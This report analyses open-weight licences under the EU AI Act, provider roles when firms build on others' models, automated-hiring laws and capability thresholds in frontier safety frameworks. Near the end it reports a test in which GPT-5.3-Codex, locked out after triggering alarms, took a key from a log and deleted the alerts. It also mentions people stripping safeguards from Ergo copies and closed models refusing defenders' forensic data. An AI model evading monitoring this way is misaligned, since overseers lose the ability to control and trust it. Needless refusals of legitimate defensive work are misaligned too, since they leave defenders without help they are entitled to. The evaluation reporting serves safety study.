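Neither definition is stricter overall. According to the European Open Source AI Index's *Mistral Large 3*, the French company Mistral published that model's weights under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence, but gave no information on its training data. The model therefore fails the Initiative's test, though its licence meets the EU's conditions. A developer that published everything and prohibited use in weapons would also fail the Initiative's test, but the Commission accepts safety terms that are proportionate and don't unfairly target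 particular users.

The exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. This makes sense, because open models are exempted for helping research and letting outsiders inspect them, and neither makes a dangerous model safe. In practice, the exemption mostly covers models trained with between 10^23 and 10^25 operations.

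### Hard cases for the exemption

Some licences exclude only very large companies. Meta's Llama licences, for example, have required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to get separate permission. The Commission lists user thresholds among the terms that disqualify a licence, so a model released on these terms isn't exempt, even though nearly everyone can use it freely. Without the exemption, the developer only has to write the documentation that other providers already write.

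A developer can publish a model's weights and also charge people to use the model on its servers. The Commission still counts the model as open if the paid service is optional, but not if people can reach the model only through the developer's own website and that site charges for access or carries paid advertisements.

The Commission also allows paid "premium versions of the model with advanced features", and a provider's later changes count as part of the same model. A developer could therefore publish an early version, keep a much better one behind an API, and argue that the exemption covers both. A regulator could reasonably object that nobody outside the company can inspect the better version's weights, but the guidelines don't address the case directly.

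Suppose a developer sends a model's weights to thousands of people who have registered for them. The Commission accepts identity checks for safety, provided they don't unfairly discriminate, for instance by country of origin. If the developer also uses the registrants' details for marketing, that counts as charging for the model. If it chooses among applicants by how they plan to use the model, the model probably doesn't count as open, because access must be open to "anyone interested". The checks can't do much to control who gets the weights, because the licence must let every approved person share them, including with people the developer rejected.

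Weights can also leak. In February 2023 Meta offered its first LLaMA model to researchers who applied, for non-commercial use only. About a week later, somebody posted the weights on the message board 4chan. Anyone could then download the weights, but without a licence, so the EU exemption wouldn't cover a leak like this.

The provider of a leaked model is harder to identify. The European Commission defines a provider as whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. The person who posts stolen weights didn't develop the model, and the developer didn't supply the weights. If the developer already sells the model in Europe through an API, it is still the provider, and it must report the theft as a serious incident if the model is a systemic-risk model. If the developer had only been testing the model in-house, there may be no provider.

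### Ergo and Mistral Large 4

On 1 December 2026 Amazon (2026) released Ergo, a model for programming and office tasks, as "a fully open-weights model". Cornelißen (2026), in *Amazon Ergo*, describes Ergo's licence as generous but not open source. People can use, fine-tune, redistribute and sell the model, including in commercial products. But a company that offers other people access to Ergo through an API needs a separate contract once its revenue passes $20 million in twelve months. This counts all revenue of the company and its affiliates, so a telephone company with revenue above that limit would need a contract even if it earned only $1,000 from hosting Ergo.

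This condition rules out the EU exemption, because the Commission doesn't accept separate commercial licences for specific uses. Ergo's licence also prohibits users from deliberately bypassing the model's safeguards. The Commission might see that as a reasonable safety term, but the passage that allows such terms is about where people use a model, and the right to modify one is supposed to have no restrictions.

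Mistral published the weights of Mistral Large 4 on 29 October under a modified version of the permissive MIT licence, with no revenue threshold. A company that sells hosted access to models, directly or through an affiliate, needs a separate licence for any commercial use of Large 4, according to Cornelißen's *Mistral Large 4* (2026). Hosted access means, among other things, that outsiders can reach the model and have "meaningful control over the inputs". The licence doesn't define that phrase. A bare API clearly gives customers such control and a button that summarises an invoice doesn't, but it's unclear whether a legal assistant with a box where lawyers can type any question does. This licence wouldn't qualify for the exemption either.

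Both models may be above the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 operations anyway. Large 4 was trained on 3,800 Nvidia chips. At 10^15 useful operations a second each, a realistic rate for Nvidia's current chips, they would reach the threshold in about a month. Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters but uses only 55 billion of them for each token. Training is usually estimated to take six operations per token for each parameter used, so Ergo would pass the threshold at about 30 trillion tokens, which is not unusual for a large model.

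Large 4 also shows that a company can call a model open before publishing its weights. When Mistral announced the model on 6 October as advancing "open-weight performance", customers could use it only through a preview API. The weights Mistral published 23 days later were for a version improved by three more weeks of reinforcement learning. If a law had exempted "open" models without specifying when the weights must be public, Mistral could have claimed the exemption during those 23 days just by promising to publish them.

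### Duties that assume control

Many safety duties, such as recalling a model, assume that the developer runs it. Anthropic could shut off Fable 5 for every user, but Amazon couldn't do that with Ergo, because everyone who already had a copy would keep it even if Amazon removed the official download.

Monitoring is also harder once weights are published. A company that runs an API can notice a customer asking for help with an attack and close the account, but if it publishes the weights, it has to rely on victims, researchers or journalists to tell it about misuse. If the model has systemic risk, the company must still report serious incidents, but it can report only those it hears about.

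The developer of an open model can correct a fault by publishing a new version, but can't make anyone install it. After the preview of Large 4, Mistral observed that the model could make it easier to attack other people's systems, and it plans to strengthen the safeguards over the coming months. Companies that run their own copies will get those improvements only if they switch to new versions, and an attacker has good reason to keep the old one. Mistral also reports that Large 4 refuses 96.6% of malicious hacking requests on average. That figure is useful for the model as published, but it doesn't apply to altered copies.

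The most useful duties for open-weight models therefore apply before publication. Afterwards, a rule can reasonably require the developer to stop distributing a dangerous version, warn the companies that host it and publish what it knows about the fault. The developer could not obey a rule that simply required it to "withdraw" the model.

### When a stranger removes the safeguards

Cornelißen reports that by 2 December, the day after Ergo's release, altered copies that bypassed its safeguards were circulating on Hugging Face. Anyone who uses them is breaking Amazon's licence, but Amazon would have to find these users to enforce it, and it is free not to enforce it at all.

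The EU's rules for model providers don't clearly assign this responsibility to anyone else. Someone who removes safeguards will rarely become a provider under the one-third test. The European Commission treats the developer who uploads a model as its provider, so Hugging Face doesn't become the provider just by hosting the files. Amazon therefore remains the provider of the original version, but it has to assess the risk of safeguard removal only if Ergo has systemic risk.

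On one view, the publisher should answer for modifications it could have foreseen, because it is the only party a regulator can reliably identify, it chose to make the weights public, and it knows that people routinely remove safeguards. California's vetoed SB 1047 took roughly this approach to model derivatives.

Opponents argue that this would end open publication. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li argued in *Fortune* in August 2024 that SB 1047 would punish original developers for other people's misuse, although no developer can predict every use of its model. A publisher would carry the risk for as long as copies existed, with no way to reduce it. A university or start-up might decide not to publish, and even a rich company might find the risk hard to insure.

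The strength of this objection depends on what "answer for" means. If the publisher had to pay for all harm that any altered copy ever caused, Li's side would probably be right. A duty to test for foreseeable changes before publication is much more limited, and developers can comply with it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes how OpenAI researchers, before the company published gpt-oss, fine-tuned it to be as capable as they could make it in biology and hacking. The fine-tuned model was still weaker than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its threshold for high risk in both areas.

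But if a test like this shows that a model would be too dangerous without its safeguards, the developer couldn't responsibly publish the weights, though it might still be able to sell access through an API. So even a limited duty could end open publication of the most capable models, though not of ordinary ones. People who think the benefits of open models depend on keeping up with closed ones will see that as a serious loss.

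Compensation law only partly settles who is responsible for an open model after publication. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Amazon would struggle to use that exclusion, since it also sells access to Ergo. It could still argue that the defect probably arose after it supplied the model. A claimant could reply that safeguards anyone can remove within a day were defective from the start.

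### The 2026 fight over open weights

The American dispute began when the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July. ComplexDiscovery's *Open weights, open questions* recounts that independent evaluators placed the model near some of the best American closed models, and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions on Chinese companies whose distillation amounted to theft. Officials were also reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models.

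On 24 July, 25 companies and organisations published an open letter asking Washington to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". By August it had more than 200 signatories, including Nvidia, Google, OpenAI, Mistral and Amazon. The letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), defines open-weight models as ones that "anyone can download, inspect, modify, and run on their own infrastructure".

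This definition leaves out training data and licence conditions, so it fits Ergo, Large 4 and Kimi K3, although the licences of all three restrict companies that sell hosted access. The signatories also compare open weights to open-source software, whose code programmers can read and correct. The comparison works for cost and competition, but less well for inspection. Someone who has only the weights can test how a model behaves and study its internal workings, but can't check what data it was trained on.

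Anthropic didn't sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on the company's website on 27 July that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He also used "open" to mean that the weights are public, whatever the licence. This mattered to him because nobody can withdraw public weights, and it is very hard to monitor their use or apply safeguards. He wanted mandatory safety tests before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, with less capable ones exempt.

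The two sides agreed on more than the publicity suggested. The letter's signatories accepted that published weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that altered versions are hard to trace. Amodei accepted that open models increase competition and give customers more control. The two sides disagreed mainly about whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers, and about what to do while that remains unknown. The signatories wanted protections based on "real and demonstrated harms", but these might come too late because published weights cannot be withdrawn.

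Both had evidence for their view of attackers and defenders. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face used an open Chinese model to help contain the attack because leading American closed models refused to process the forensic data. This is an advantage of open weights, though closed-model developers could reduce it by having their models refuse trusted defenders less often. Amodei's example was biology, where he feared that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while developing a defence takes years. Success in defending against cyberattacks wouldn't settle whether defenders could keep up in biology.

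Each side also had money at stake. Nvidia sells chips to companies that run their own models, and Anthropic sells access to closed ones. The law firm Mishcon de Reya argued that Anthropic's concern about Chinese capabilities was about power in "the wrong state's hands", not safety. That is a fair criticism of Amodei's first concern, about authoritarian governments, but not of his proposal for tests, which would apply to American models too.

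Neither the letter nor Amodei's reply specified who should be responsible when someone other than the developer alters a published model. A ban on Chinese models would have raised a similar problem. If an American start-up had fine-tuned Kimi K3 and published the result under its own name, officials would have had to decide whether the new model was still Chinese.

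## Who provides an AI system, and who uses it, when one company builds on another's model?

Most companies that sell AI products sell wrappers around other companies' models and never train or alter a model themselves. Suppose a software firm builds a hiring product on a large developer's API, adds its own instructions and tools, and sells it under its own name. The product reads CVs and returns a ranked shortlist. A retailer buys it, and someone who applied for a job in one of the retailer's shops gets a rejection email.

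Under the EU's AI Act, the developer is the provider of the model, and the software firm is the provider of the system it built around that model. The retailer is a deployer, which Springlex's *Article 25 Responsibilities along the AI value chain* defines as a body "using an AI system under its authority". The applicant is neither, even if they asked a chatbot to improve the CV, because the definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional activity.

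The software firm has the most obligations. The Act lists recruitment as a high-risk use, so the firm will have to put the tool through a conformity assessment, which checks it against requirements on matters such as risk management, data and human oversight. These rules apply from 2 December 2027. If the retailer had built the same tool for its own HR department, it would be both provider and deployer, because the Act also covers systems that a company puts into service for its own use.

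### How a customer becomes the provider

Article 25 of the Act can shift the provider's duties to a company further down the supply chain. Under the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 25*, the retailer becomes the provider if it puts its own "name or trademark" on the hiring tool, although its contract with the software firm can leave the duties with that firm. Many vendors let customers add a logo to the page where applicants upload their CVs. It's debatable whether that makes the retailer the provider, so a cautious retailer would want the contract to specify who has the duties.

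The retailer also becomes the provider if it makes a "substantial modification" to the tool, and in this case Article 25 makes no exception for contracts that allocate the duties differently. A modification is substantial if the original conformity assessment didn't foresee it and it either affects compliance or changes the intended purpose. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, imagines an HR department that starts using a hiring tool to choose existing staff for promotion, feeds it attendance records and performance reviews, and adds a feature that analyses video recordings of candidates. Schnurr thinks this would probably count as a substantial modification. The answer is less clear if the department only extends the tool from entry-level jobs to every job, or lowers the score needed for the shortlist in the vendor's own settings.

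Because the test compares each change with the original assessment, the software firm can influence the result by choosing which uses to assess before it sells the tool. If it assessed the tool only for ranking shop assistants, a customer who uses it to rank accountants may have modified it. Assessing the tool for all jobs would probably prevent this, but the firm would have to pay for a much larger assessment.

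A customer can become a provider by giving a system a new high-risk purpose, even without any technical change. Schnurr applies this to a company that licenses a general-purpose system and builds a recruiting tool on it with little more than a prompt template. The harder case is a company that gives all its staff a general assistant, which people in HR then use to summarise CVs or compare candidates' skills. If this use made the company a provider, many ordinary customers would become providers of high-risk systems and would have to carry out conformity assessments on software they can't inspect.

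The answer may depend on how the assistant's maker advertised it. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system presented as suitable for almost anything counts as intended for high-risk uses too, unless the provider consistently excludes them. Excluding them in the terms of service isn't enough if the sales material promotes them. DLA Piper (2026) reads this as a presumption against broadly marketed systems and thinks it may be hard to rebut, since many companies advertise their assistants for HR work.

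The customer's legal role can therefore depend, oddly, on how the maker describes the assistant. If the maker advertises it for hiring, the assistant is already high-risk, and an employer that ranks candidates with it is only a deployer. If the maker excludes hiring in all its materials, an employer that uses it to rank candidates has arguably changed its purpose and become the provider. This is fair to the maker and gives the employer a reason to obey the exclusion, but it puts the heaviest duties on the party that knows least about the system. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25. The draft guidelines on high-risk systems are due to be finalized by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026).

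A new provider needs information from the old one. Article 25 requires the initial provider of a system to hand over technical documentation, disclose known limitations and give access for testing, unless it clearly specified that nobody may turn the system into a high-risk one. A separate paragraph, which has no similar exception, requires anyone who supplies a model or component for a high-risk system to agree in writing on what help it will give. Schnurr says it's unclear whether a company that has validly refused to help under the first paragraph may still have to help under the second. If it doesn't have to, the employer in the last example would have to carry out an assessment without any right to the documents it needs.

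The software firm can even become the provider of the *model* if the developer has clearly excluded the Union market and the firm sells a product containing the model there anyway. The firm would have to write a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data for a model it has only ever sent prompts to. If the model had systemic risk, the firm would also have to evaluate it and protect it against theft, though it doesn't hold the weights. The firm couldn't realistically comply, so in practice the developer's exclusion works as a ban on selling the product in the Union.

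### The United States and China

California and New York have nothing comparable. Both states define a frontier developer as someone who has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model, so a firm that only builds on an API isn't one, however many customers it has. Neither state's law requires anyone to report on the hiring tool, or on a much riskier product built the same way.

China's approach falls in between. Its 2023 interim measures on generative AI require companies to complete a security assessment and then file any public-facing service that could influence public opinion. An app that directly calls an already filed model can instead go through a simpler registration with a local office. The Cyberspace Administration of China reported in January 2025 that 302 services had been filed by the end of 2024, and that 105 apps or functions had used the simpler registration during that year.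 An app must also display the name of the model it uses and its filing or registration number.

Unlike either American law, the Chinese approach at least lets the authorities see which products depend on which models. But it relies on the word "directly". A company that fine-tunes a filed model before building on it may no longer be calling that model directly, and the notice doesn't specify how much a model can change before its use stops counting as direct.

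### Several models, or one model with tools

Suppose the software firm sends simple CVs to a cheap model and complicated ones to an expensive model from a different developer. Each developer is the provider of its own model, and the firm is the provider of one system. The firm can't escape the high-risk rules by calling one part a summariser and another a sorter, because the European Commission would assess such "split architectures" as a whole. A genuinely separable part that doesn't shape decisions, such as one that converts scanned CVs into text, can still be exempt.

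Products that switch between models are harder to assess when the list of models keeps changing. Schnurr points out that replacing the model inside a hiring tool can significantly change its accuracy, which may be a substantial modification unless the original assessment anticipated it. In that case, the firm would remain the provider but would need a new conformity assessment. A product that switches to the newest model every week would therefore need either a fixed list of approved models or an assessment that sets limits any new model must meet.

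Compute thresholds still apply to each model separately. If a product switches among three models that each took 6 × 10^25 operations to train, nobody has trained a model with 1.8 × 10^26 operations. Because California defines a model as a kind of "machine-based system", a regulator might treat the whole product as one model, but the firm still wouldn't have trained it. That seems the right result for a simple router, which may be no more capable than the best model it uses.

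Connected systems can also fail when no single provider has done anything wrong. Schnurr describes a hospital where one vendor's system estimates patients' risk before surgery and another's uses that estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm afterwards. The first vendor improves its system for elderly patients, in an update it had anticipated in its assessment. The second system now receives scores unlike the ones its maker validated it on, and may raise the alarm too late. Neither vendor has made a substantial modification. The Commission's draft would help classify the combination as high-risk, but somebody still has to be its provider. The hospital is the obvious candidate because it connected the systems, but it is probably the least able to test them.

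Tools can make a product more capable than the model inside it. If a firm gives a model a browser, a place to run code and instructions to keep trying until it succeeds, the product might be much better at breaking into networks than the model was when it only answered questions. The firm hasn't used any training compute, so it isn't the provider of a new model under the Commission's one-third test. It is the provider of a system, but hacking isn't on the list of high-risk uses.

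That leaves the model's developer, whose duties cover a customer's product only to the extent that the developer foresaw it. This division is reasonable for common tools that the developer can test itself. The developer can also cut off a customer's access. The division works badly when the important work is in the customer's private software. Under California's vetoed SB 1047, such a product could have counted as a derivative of the model, which would have left the developer partly responsible.

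### When a person signs the decision

If the retailer receives 400 applications, the tool may score each one out of 100. A recruiter reads the 20 with the highest scores, interviews five people, and signs one job offer and 399 rejections. Nobody read the other 380 applications, so the retailer rejected those applicants on their scores alone, even though it could say that a person made every decision.

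New York City was the first place to require bias audits of automated hiring and promotion tools. Under the New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), enforced since July 2023, an employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor test it every year for differences by sex, race and ethnicity. The employer must also publish the results and notify candidates. The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". Under the city's rules, this means that the employer relies on a score or similar output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways.

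Because the law compares the score's weight with the weight of each other criterion, it can miss the employer that relies on the tool more. An employer that gives the score a weight of 24% and four other criteria 19% each is covered. An employer that gives the score 40%, an interview 40% and references 20% is not, because the score doesn't outweigh the interview. An employer can also avoid coverage by changing a weight in an internal document, and people outside the company won't know.

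The EU's Court of Justice looked instead at what happened in practice. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sells lenders scores that estimate how likely people are to repay their debts. After a lender refused someone a loan, SCHUFA declined to explain in detail how it had calculated the score, and argued that the lender had made the decision. EU data protection law restricts significant decisions based "solely" on automated processing. In December 2023 the court held that producing the score was itself such a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led banks to refuse a loan.

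The court rejected SCHUFA's reading mainly because it would have left a gap. The lender made the decision but couldn't explain the score, and SCHUFA, which could explain it, claimed not to have decided anything. The same problem exists in hiring, where the retailer can rarely explain how the software firm's tool works. But the judgment may not apply as clearly to the software firm. SCHUFA produced its scores on its own account, whereas a hiring vendor usually processes applications on the employer's behalf, so it is more natural to treat the employer as the decision-maker. "Draws strongly" is also vague. It clearly covers a lender that nearly always follows the score, but it's unclear whether it covers one that follows it 60% of the time.

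This argument mostly doesn't arise under the AI Act. According to the Commission's draft, human involvement has no effect on whether a use is on the high-risk list, because the classification depends on what the provider intends the system for, not on how a customer later organises its decisions. Human involvement can help show that a system only does narrow or preparatory work, which may exempt it, but a provider can't get the exemption just by requiring a person to approve the output. Systems that profile people can't be exempt.

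Colorado's 2024 AI act covered systems that were a "substantial factor" in important decisions. On 14 May 2026, the governor signed a replacement that covers technology that "materially influences" decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, loans and health care. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) suggests that this may be a lower threshold, because an output now only has to be a "non-de minimis" (more than trivial) factor. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), the new law was due to take effect on 1 January 2027 unless xAI's court challenge delayed it.

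That is true of the first half of the definition, but the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) also requires that the output "affects the outcome". An employer could argue that a low score changed nothing because the recruiter would have rejected the candidate anyway. The bill weakens this argument by giving ranking and scoring as examples of how an output can affect an outcome. Still, only the employer knows what its recruiter would have done without the score.

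The act excludes tools that people use "solely" to summarise, organise or present information for human review. This is sensible for a program that puts CVs in alphabetical order, but a summary can determine who gets an interview by what it omits, and a line such as "limited management experience" is a judgement about the candidate even without a number. The act also excludes chatbots if nobody markets, configures or intends them for important decisions and their usage policy prohibits such use. Colorado's act refers to what "a person" intends, whereas the Commission looks mainly at how the provider presents a system. A chatbot may therefore lose the exclusion if a recruiter opens it to rank candidates.

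The table shows how each of the four tests applies to a job in the territory it covers. The first three rows concern a tool that its maker sells for ranking applicants.

| What the employer does | New York City | EU data protection law after SCHUFA | EU AI Act | Colorado |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never reads applications below a certain score | Covered | Probably covered | High-risk | Covered |
| Gives the score and an interview 40% each | Not covered | Unclear | High-risk | Covered |
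| Chooses first, then looks at a score that changes nothing | Not covered | Probably not covered | High-risk | Probably not covered |
| Has a general chatbot summarise CVs | Probably not covered | Probably not covered | Disputed | Probably not covered |

Colorado's law also defines "meaningful human review", which a rejected applicant can request where it is commercially reasonable. The reviewer must have the authority to change the decision, consider the original evidence, have training, understand the main factors behind the output and "not default to the system output". This is much better than requiring only a signature. The duty to provide review arises once the law applies, so an employer can't escape the law by adding a reviewer. The ban on defaulting to the output will be the hardest condition to prove, because a reviewer who agrees with the tool 98% of the time may be deferring to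 it, or the tool may be good.

Colorado assigns responsibility along the supply chain more narrowly than the EU does. The software firm is a "developer" and must give the retailer documentation. The company whose model it uses is a developer only if that company designed or marketed the model for such decisions. It is not a developer if the software firm integrated the model without the model company's actual knowledge. This gives model companies a reason not to ask what their customers are building.

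### What happened in New York

*Null Compliance* (2024) is the best evidence of what employers do when they can decide for themselves whether a definition covers them. In October and November 2023, a few months after enforcement of Local Law 144 began, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The students and the researchers who checked their findings confirmed 18 published audits and 13 notices to candidates. The 267 employers advertising jobs in the city accounted for 14 of the audits and 12 of the notices.

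The researchers expressly warn against concluding that about 95% of employers were breaking the law. An employer with no audit on its website might not use such a tool, might give it too little weight to be covered, or might still be looking for an auditor. It may also have posted the audit where the students couldn't find it, or be breaking the law. The researchers call this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can confirm that an employer has complied but not that it hasn't. The sample was also unusual because it consisted largely of employers that hire Cornell graduates.

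The employers' explanations suggest that the definition mattered. Of the 26 that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One said it used automated tools elsewhere but avoided using them for jobs in New York City, a form of compliance that produced no audit. Another employer in the study published an audit but argued in a long disclaimer that its tool wasn't covered.

Of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits, only nine were below 0.8, the level at which American regulators traditionally begin to suspect discrimination. An impact ratio divides one group's selection rate by that of the most-selected group. The tools may have been fair, or employers may have withheld bad results. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market fell below 0.8 and that some clients had paid for an audit and then not published it. An employer with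 a bad result has a strong reason not to publish, because publishing could help someone sue for discrimination, while the maximum penalty under Local Law 144 is $1,500 per violation per day. This evidence doesn't prove that any particular employer hid a bad result.

City and state officials later had more access than the students and still disagreed with each other. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and found it "ineffective". According to AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 statistics*, the city's consumer and worker protection agency had examined 32 companies and found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential violations in the same group. One company may account for several of these, but a gap that large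 suggests that the trouble came partly from weak enforcement and not only from unclear wording.

The law relies heavily on complaints, and an applicant can't easily complain about a tool without knowing that the employer used one. The agency has promised more active enforcement. That should reveal covered employers that ignore the law, but it will do little about employers that have arranged their criteria so that the tool's score never outweighs the others. Requiring employers to record why they think a tool isn't covered, and to show the record to inspectors, would help with both problems.

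### An agent with one instruction

Suppose a manager at the retailer tells a general-purpose agent to fill a vacancy by Friday, then goes home. Over the next nine hours the agent writes an advertisement, collects applications, opens an account with an online screening service, ranks the candidates, rejects most of them by email and books interviews with the rest.

The retailer is clearly the deployer of the agent, since the manager gave the instruction on the retailer's behalf. It is probably also the deployer of the screening service, although nobody there knows that the service exists. The AI Act defines a deployer as a person or organization that uses an AI system under its authority, and the agent had no authority except the retailer's. If the retailer were not the service's deployer, nobody would be, and a company could avoid its duties by delegating more.

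It is harder to say who gave the agent a high-risk purpose. The manager asked for a new employee, so recruitment was at least the task's intended purpose. If the manager had asked the agent to cut staffing costs, it might have ranked existing employees for dismissal without anyone having thought of it. Schnurr argues that Article 25 is poorly suited to systems whose purpose emerges from their own behaviour rather than from a deliberate choice to deploy them. The Commission's draft covers agents whose linked actions together serve "an intended high-risk purpose", which doesn't help when nobody intended one. The maker's marketing might decide the question, because an agent advertised as able to run a whole office would probably count as intended for high-risk uses from the start.

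Colorado's test is easier to apply because it depends on whether an output affected the decision, regardless of what anyone intended. But the retailer must notify applicants before it uses a covered tool, and it can't do that if the agent chooses the tool without the retailer's knowledge. The retailer would have to require approval before the agent makes such decisions, or warn every applicant that it might use a covered tool.

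An agent's decisions can also affect people when no one counts as its deployer. If a parent tells an agent to find a nanny and it rejects 40 applicants overnight, the parent's use is arguably personal and non-professional, so the parent isn't a deployer under the AI Act. The applicants would have to rely on the agent's provider, whose duties depend on whether it offered the agent for use in hiring. A rule could close this gap by treating whoever instructs an agent as the user of everything it then does, but that would be harsh on parents, who can't foresee which tools an agent will choose. Makers are better placed to have their agents stop and ask before rejecting anyone.

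## When has a model crossed a capability threshold?

The triggers discussed so far mostly depend on what somebody does with a model, such as training it or selling access to it, but the thresholds in a frontier safety framework depend on what the model can do. Nobody can determine that from a contract or a count of computing operations.

A capability threshold has four parts. The developer describes a dangerous ability, chooses tests that should detect it, decides what the results mean, and applies the safeguards it has promised for models at that level. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The table shows the four parts for High cybersecurity. "Misalignment" here means that a model acts against its developer's wishes.

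| Part | OpenAI's version | What a reader could dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | The model "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for example by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" | How well defended a "reasonably hardened" target is |
| Tests | Hacking exercises, with indicative scores that OpenAI sets in advance | Whether a high score proves the ability or only makes it possible |
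| Decision | An internal Safety Advisory Group applies "holistic judgment", and OpenAI's leaders accept or reject its advice | How much other evidence it takes to outweigh a score |
| Safeguards | Protection against theft and misuse, and against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment" | How much internal use is "large-scale" |

### Help compared with what?

A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for biology and chemistry if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats. "Counterfactual" means help beyond what the novices would have had without the model, so whether a model reaches the threshold depends on what else they could use. OpenAI's baseline is unlimited access to the tools of 2021, before ChatGPT existed. A fixed date is sensible because, if the baseline were today's tools, each dangerous model on the market would make the next one look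 less dangerous.

OpenAI may lower its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection. Before doing so, it must judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the competitor's.

The word "meaningful" in the threshold has no numerical definition. Suppose 2 out of 100 novices complete a dangerous laboratory task with 2021 tools and 6 out of 100 complete it with the model. The model has tripled the success rate but enabled only four more novices in a hundred to succeed. A critic pointed out in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the threshold could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. The critic was also concerned about the word "automating" in the cybersecurity threshold, because models might make human hackers far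 more effective before they automate anything.

In its framework, Google promises to run new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". The wording is from Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article based on the work of the Midas Project, which tracks whether AI companies keep their safety promises. In February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode for Gemini 3. The updated Deep Think scored 84.6% on a set of abstract reasoning puzzles, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro.

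Google told the group that the evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro still applied because Deep Think ran on that model, and later added that it had done further safety evaluations. A week after the update, it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a separate model card, which led Gallagher to suspect that Deep Think had already been running on the new model. The phrase "material increase in performance" isn't limited to dangerous tasks, and this increase was large, though Google could argue that puzzles have little to do with dangerous abilities.

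### One model, different results

Whether a model "can" do something also depends on the tools and the number of attempts testers give it. Suppose a developer considers a threshold crossed if a model is more likely than not to break into a test network within the attempts allowed. The model succeeds in 5% of attempts with basic tools and 20% with better ones, and each attempt costs $20. If *p* is the success rate, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

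| Tools | Attempts | Cost | Chance of at least one success | Threshold crossed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 1 | $20 | 5% | No |
| Basic | 12 | $240 | 46% | No |
| Basic | 16 | $320 | 56% | Yes |
| Better | 1 | $20 | 20% | No |
| Better | 4 | $80 | 59% | Yes |

The formula assumes that the attempts are independent. If the network requires a skill the model lacks, every attempt will fail.

Developers use different counting rules. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes three for a single model. On simulated networks, the model passed if it succeeded at least once in 16 trials, so a pass could mean a success rate anywhere from 6% to 100%. On hacking puzzles, OpenAI measured whether at least one of 12 attempts succeeded. On flaws in web applications, it measured how often a single attempt succeeded, because an attacker who needs many attempts is easier to detect. These rules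 suit different attackers, since a criminal who targets a thousand companies needs only one success, while a spy inside one well-guarded network may be caught at the first mistake.

People can also disagree about what counts as a success. In one exercise, GPT-5.3-Codex set off so many alarms that the system locked it out. The model then found a key in a log, deleted the alerts and finished the task. OpenAI closed this gap, the model failed the corrected exercise, and the published result is a failure. Recording a failure is fair if the exercise is meant to test stealth, but real networks have careless gaps too.

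Outside testers got mixed results with the same model. The security company Irregular gave it up to 1,000 turns per challenge, and the model succeeded in 86% of runs on simulated network attacks. It solved nothing on another Irregular test, which requires planning an attack in several stages. People could cite these results either for or against calling the model highly capable.

OpenAI tries to limit this freedom in its framework. Its tests should approximate what a determined adversary could get out of the model, using the highest settings, the best available supporting software and a version that almost never refuses. OpenAI treats the result as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". The framework's critic objected that the purpose of testing is to find an upper limit, so developers should add a margin for what better methods might reveal. In May 2026 OpenAI promised "appropriate safety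 margins" in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a second policy written to meet legal requirements, but didn't specify how large they would be.

### When the tests stop working

A developer learns little from a test once every new model gets nearly full marks. GPT-5.3-Codex did no better than its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, on the hacking puzzles, and scored 90% against 87% on the web applications. OpenAI had kept the older model below High because it wasn't consistent enough, and measured consistency with the web application benchmark. It ran each of that benchmark's 34 challenges three times, so the difference came to about three attempts out of 102. The decision to treat the newer model as High had better support from the simulated networks, where it scored 80% against the older model's 53%.

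By September, a later OpenAI model called Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company worried that the model might have seen answers during training (contamination). It built a replacement test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws.

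OpenAI also had experts test Astra against a well-defended browser and operating system. Expert testing gives better evidence than a benchmark score, but it takes longer, and the results are harder to compare with what other experts found in an earlier model.

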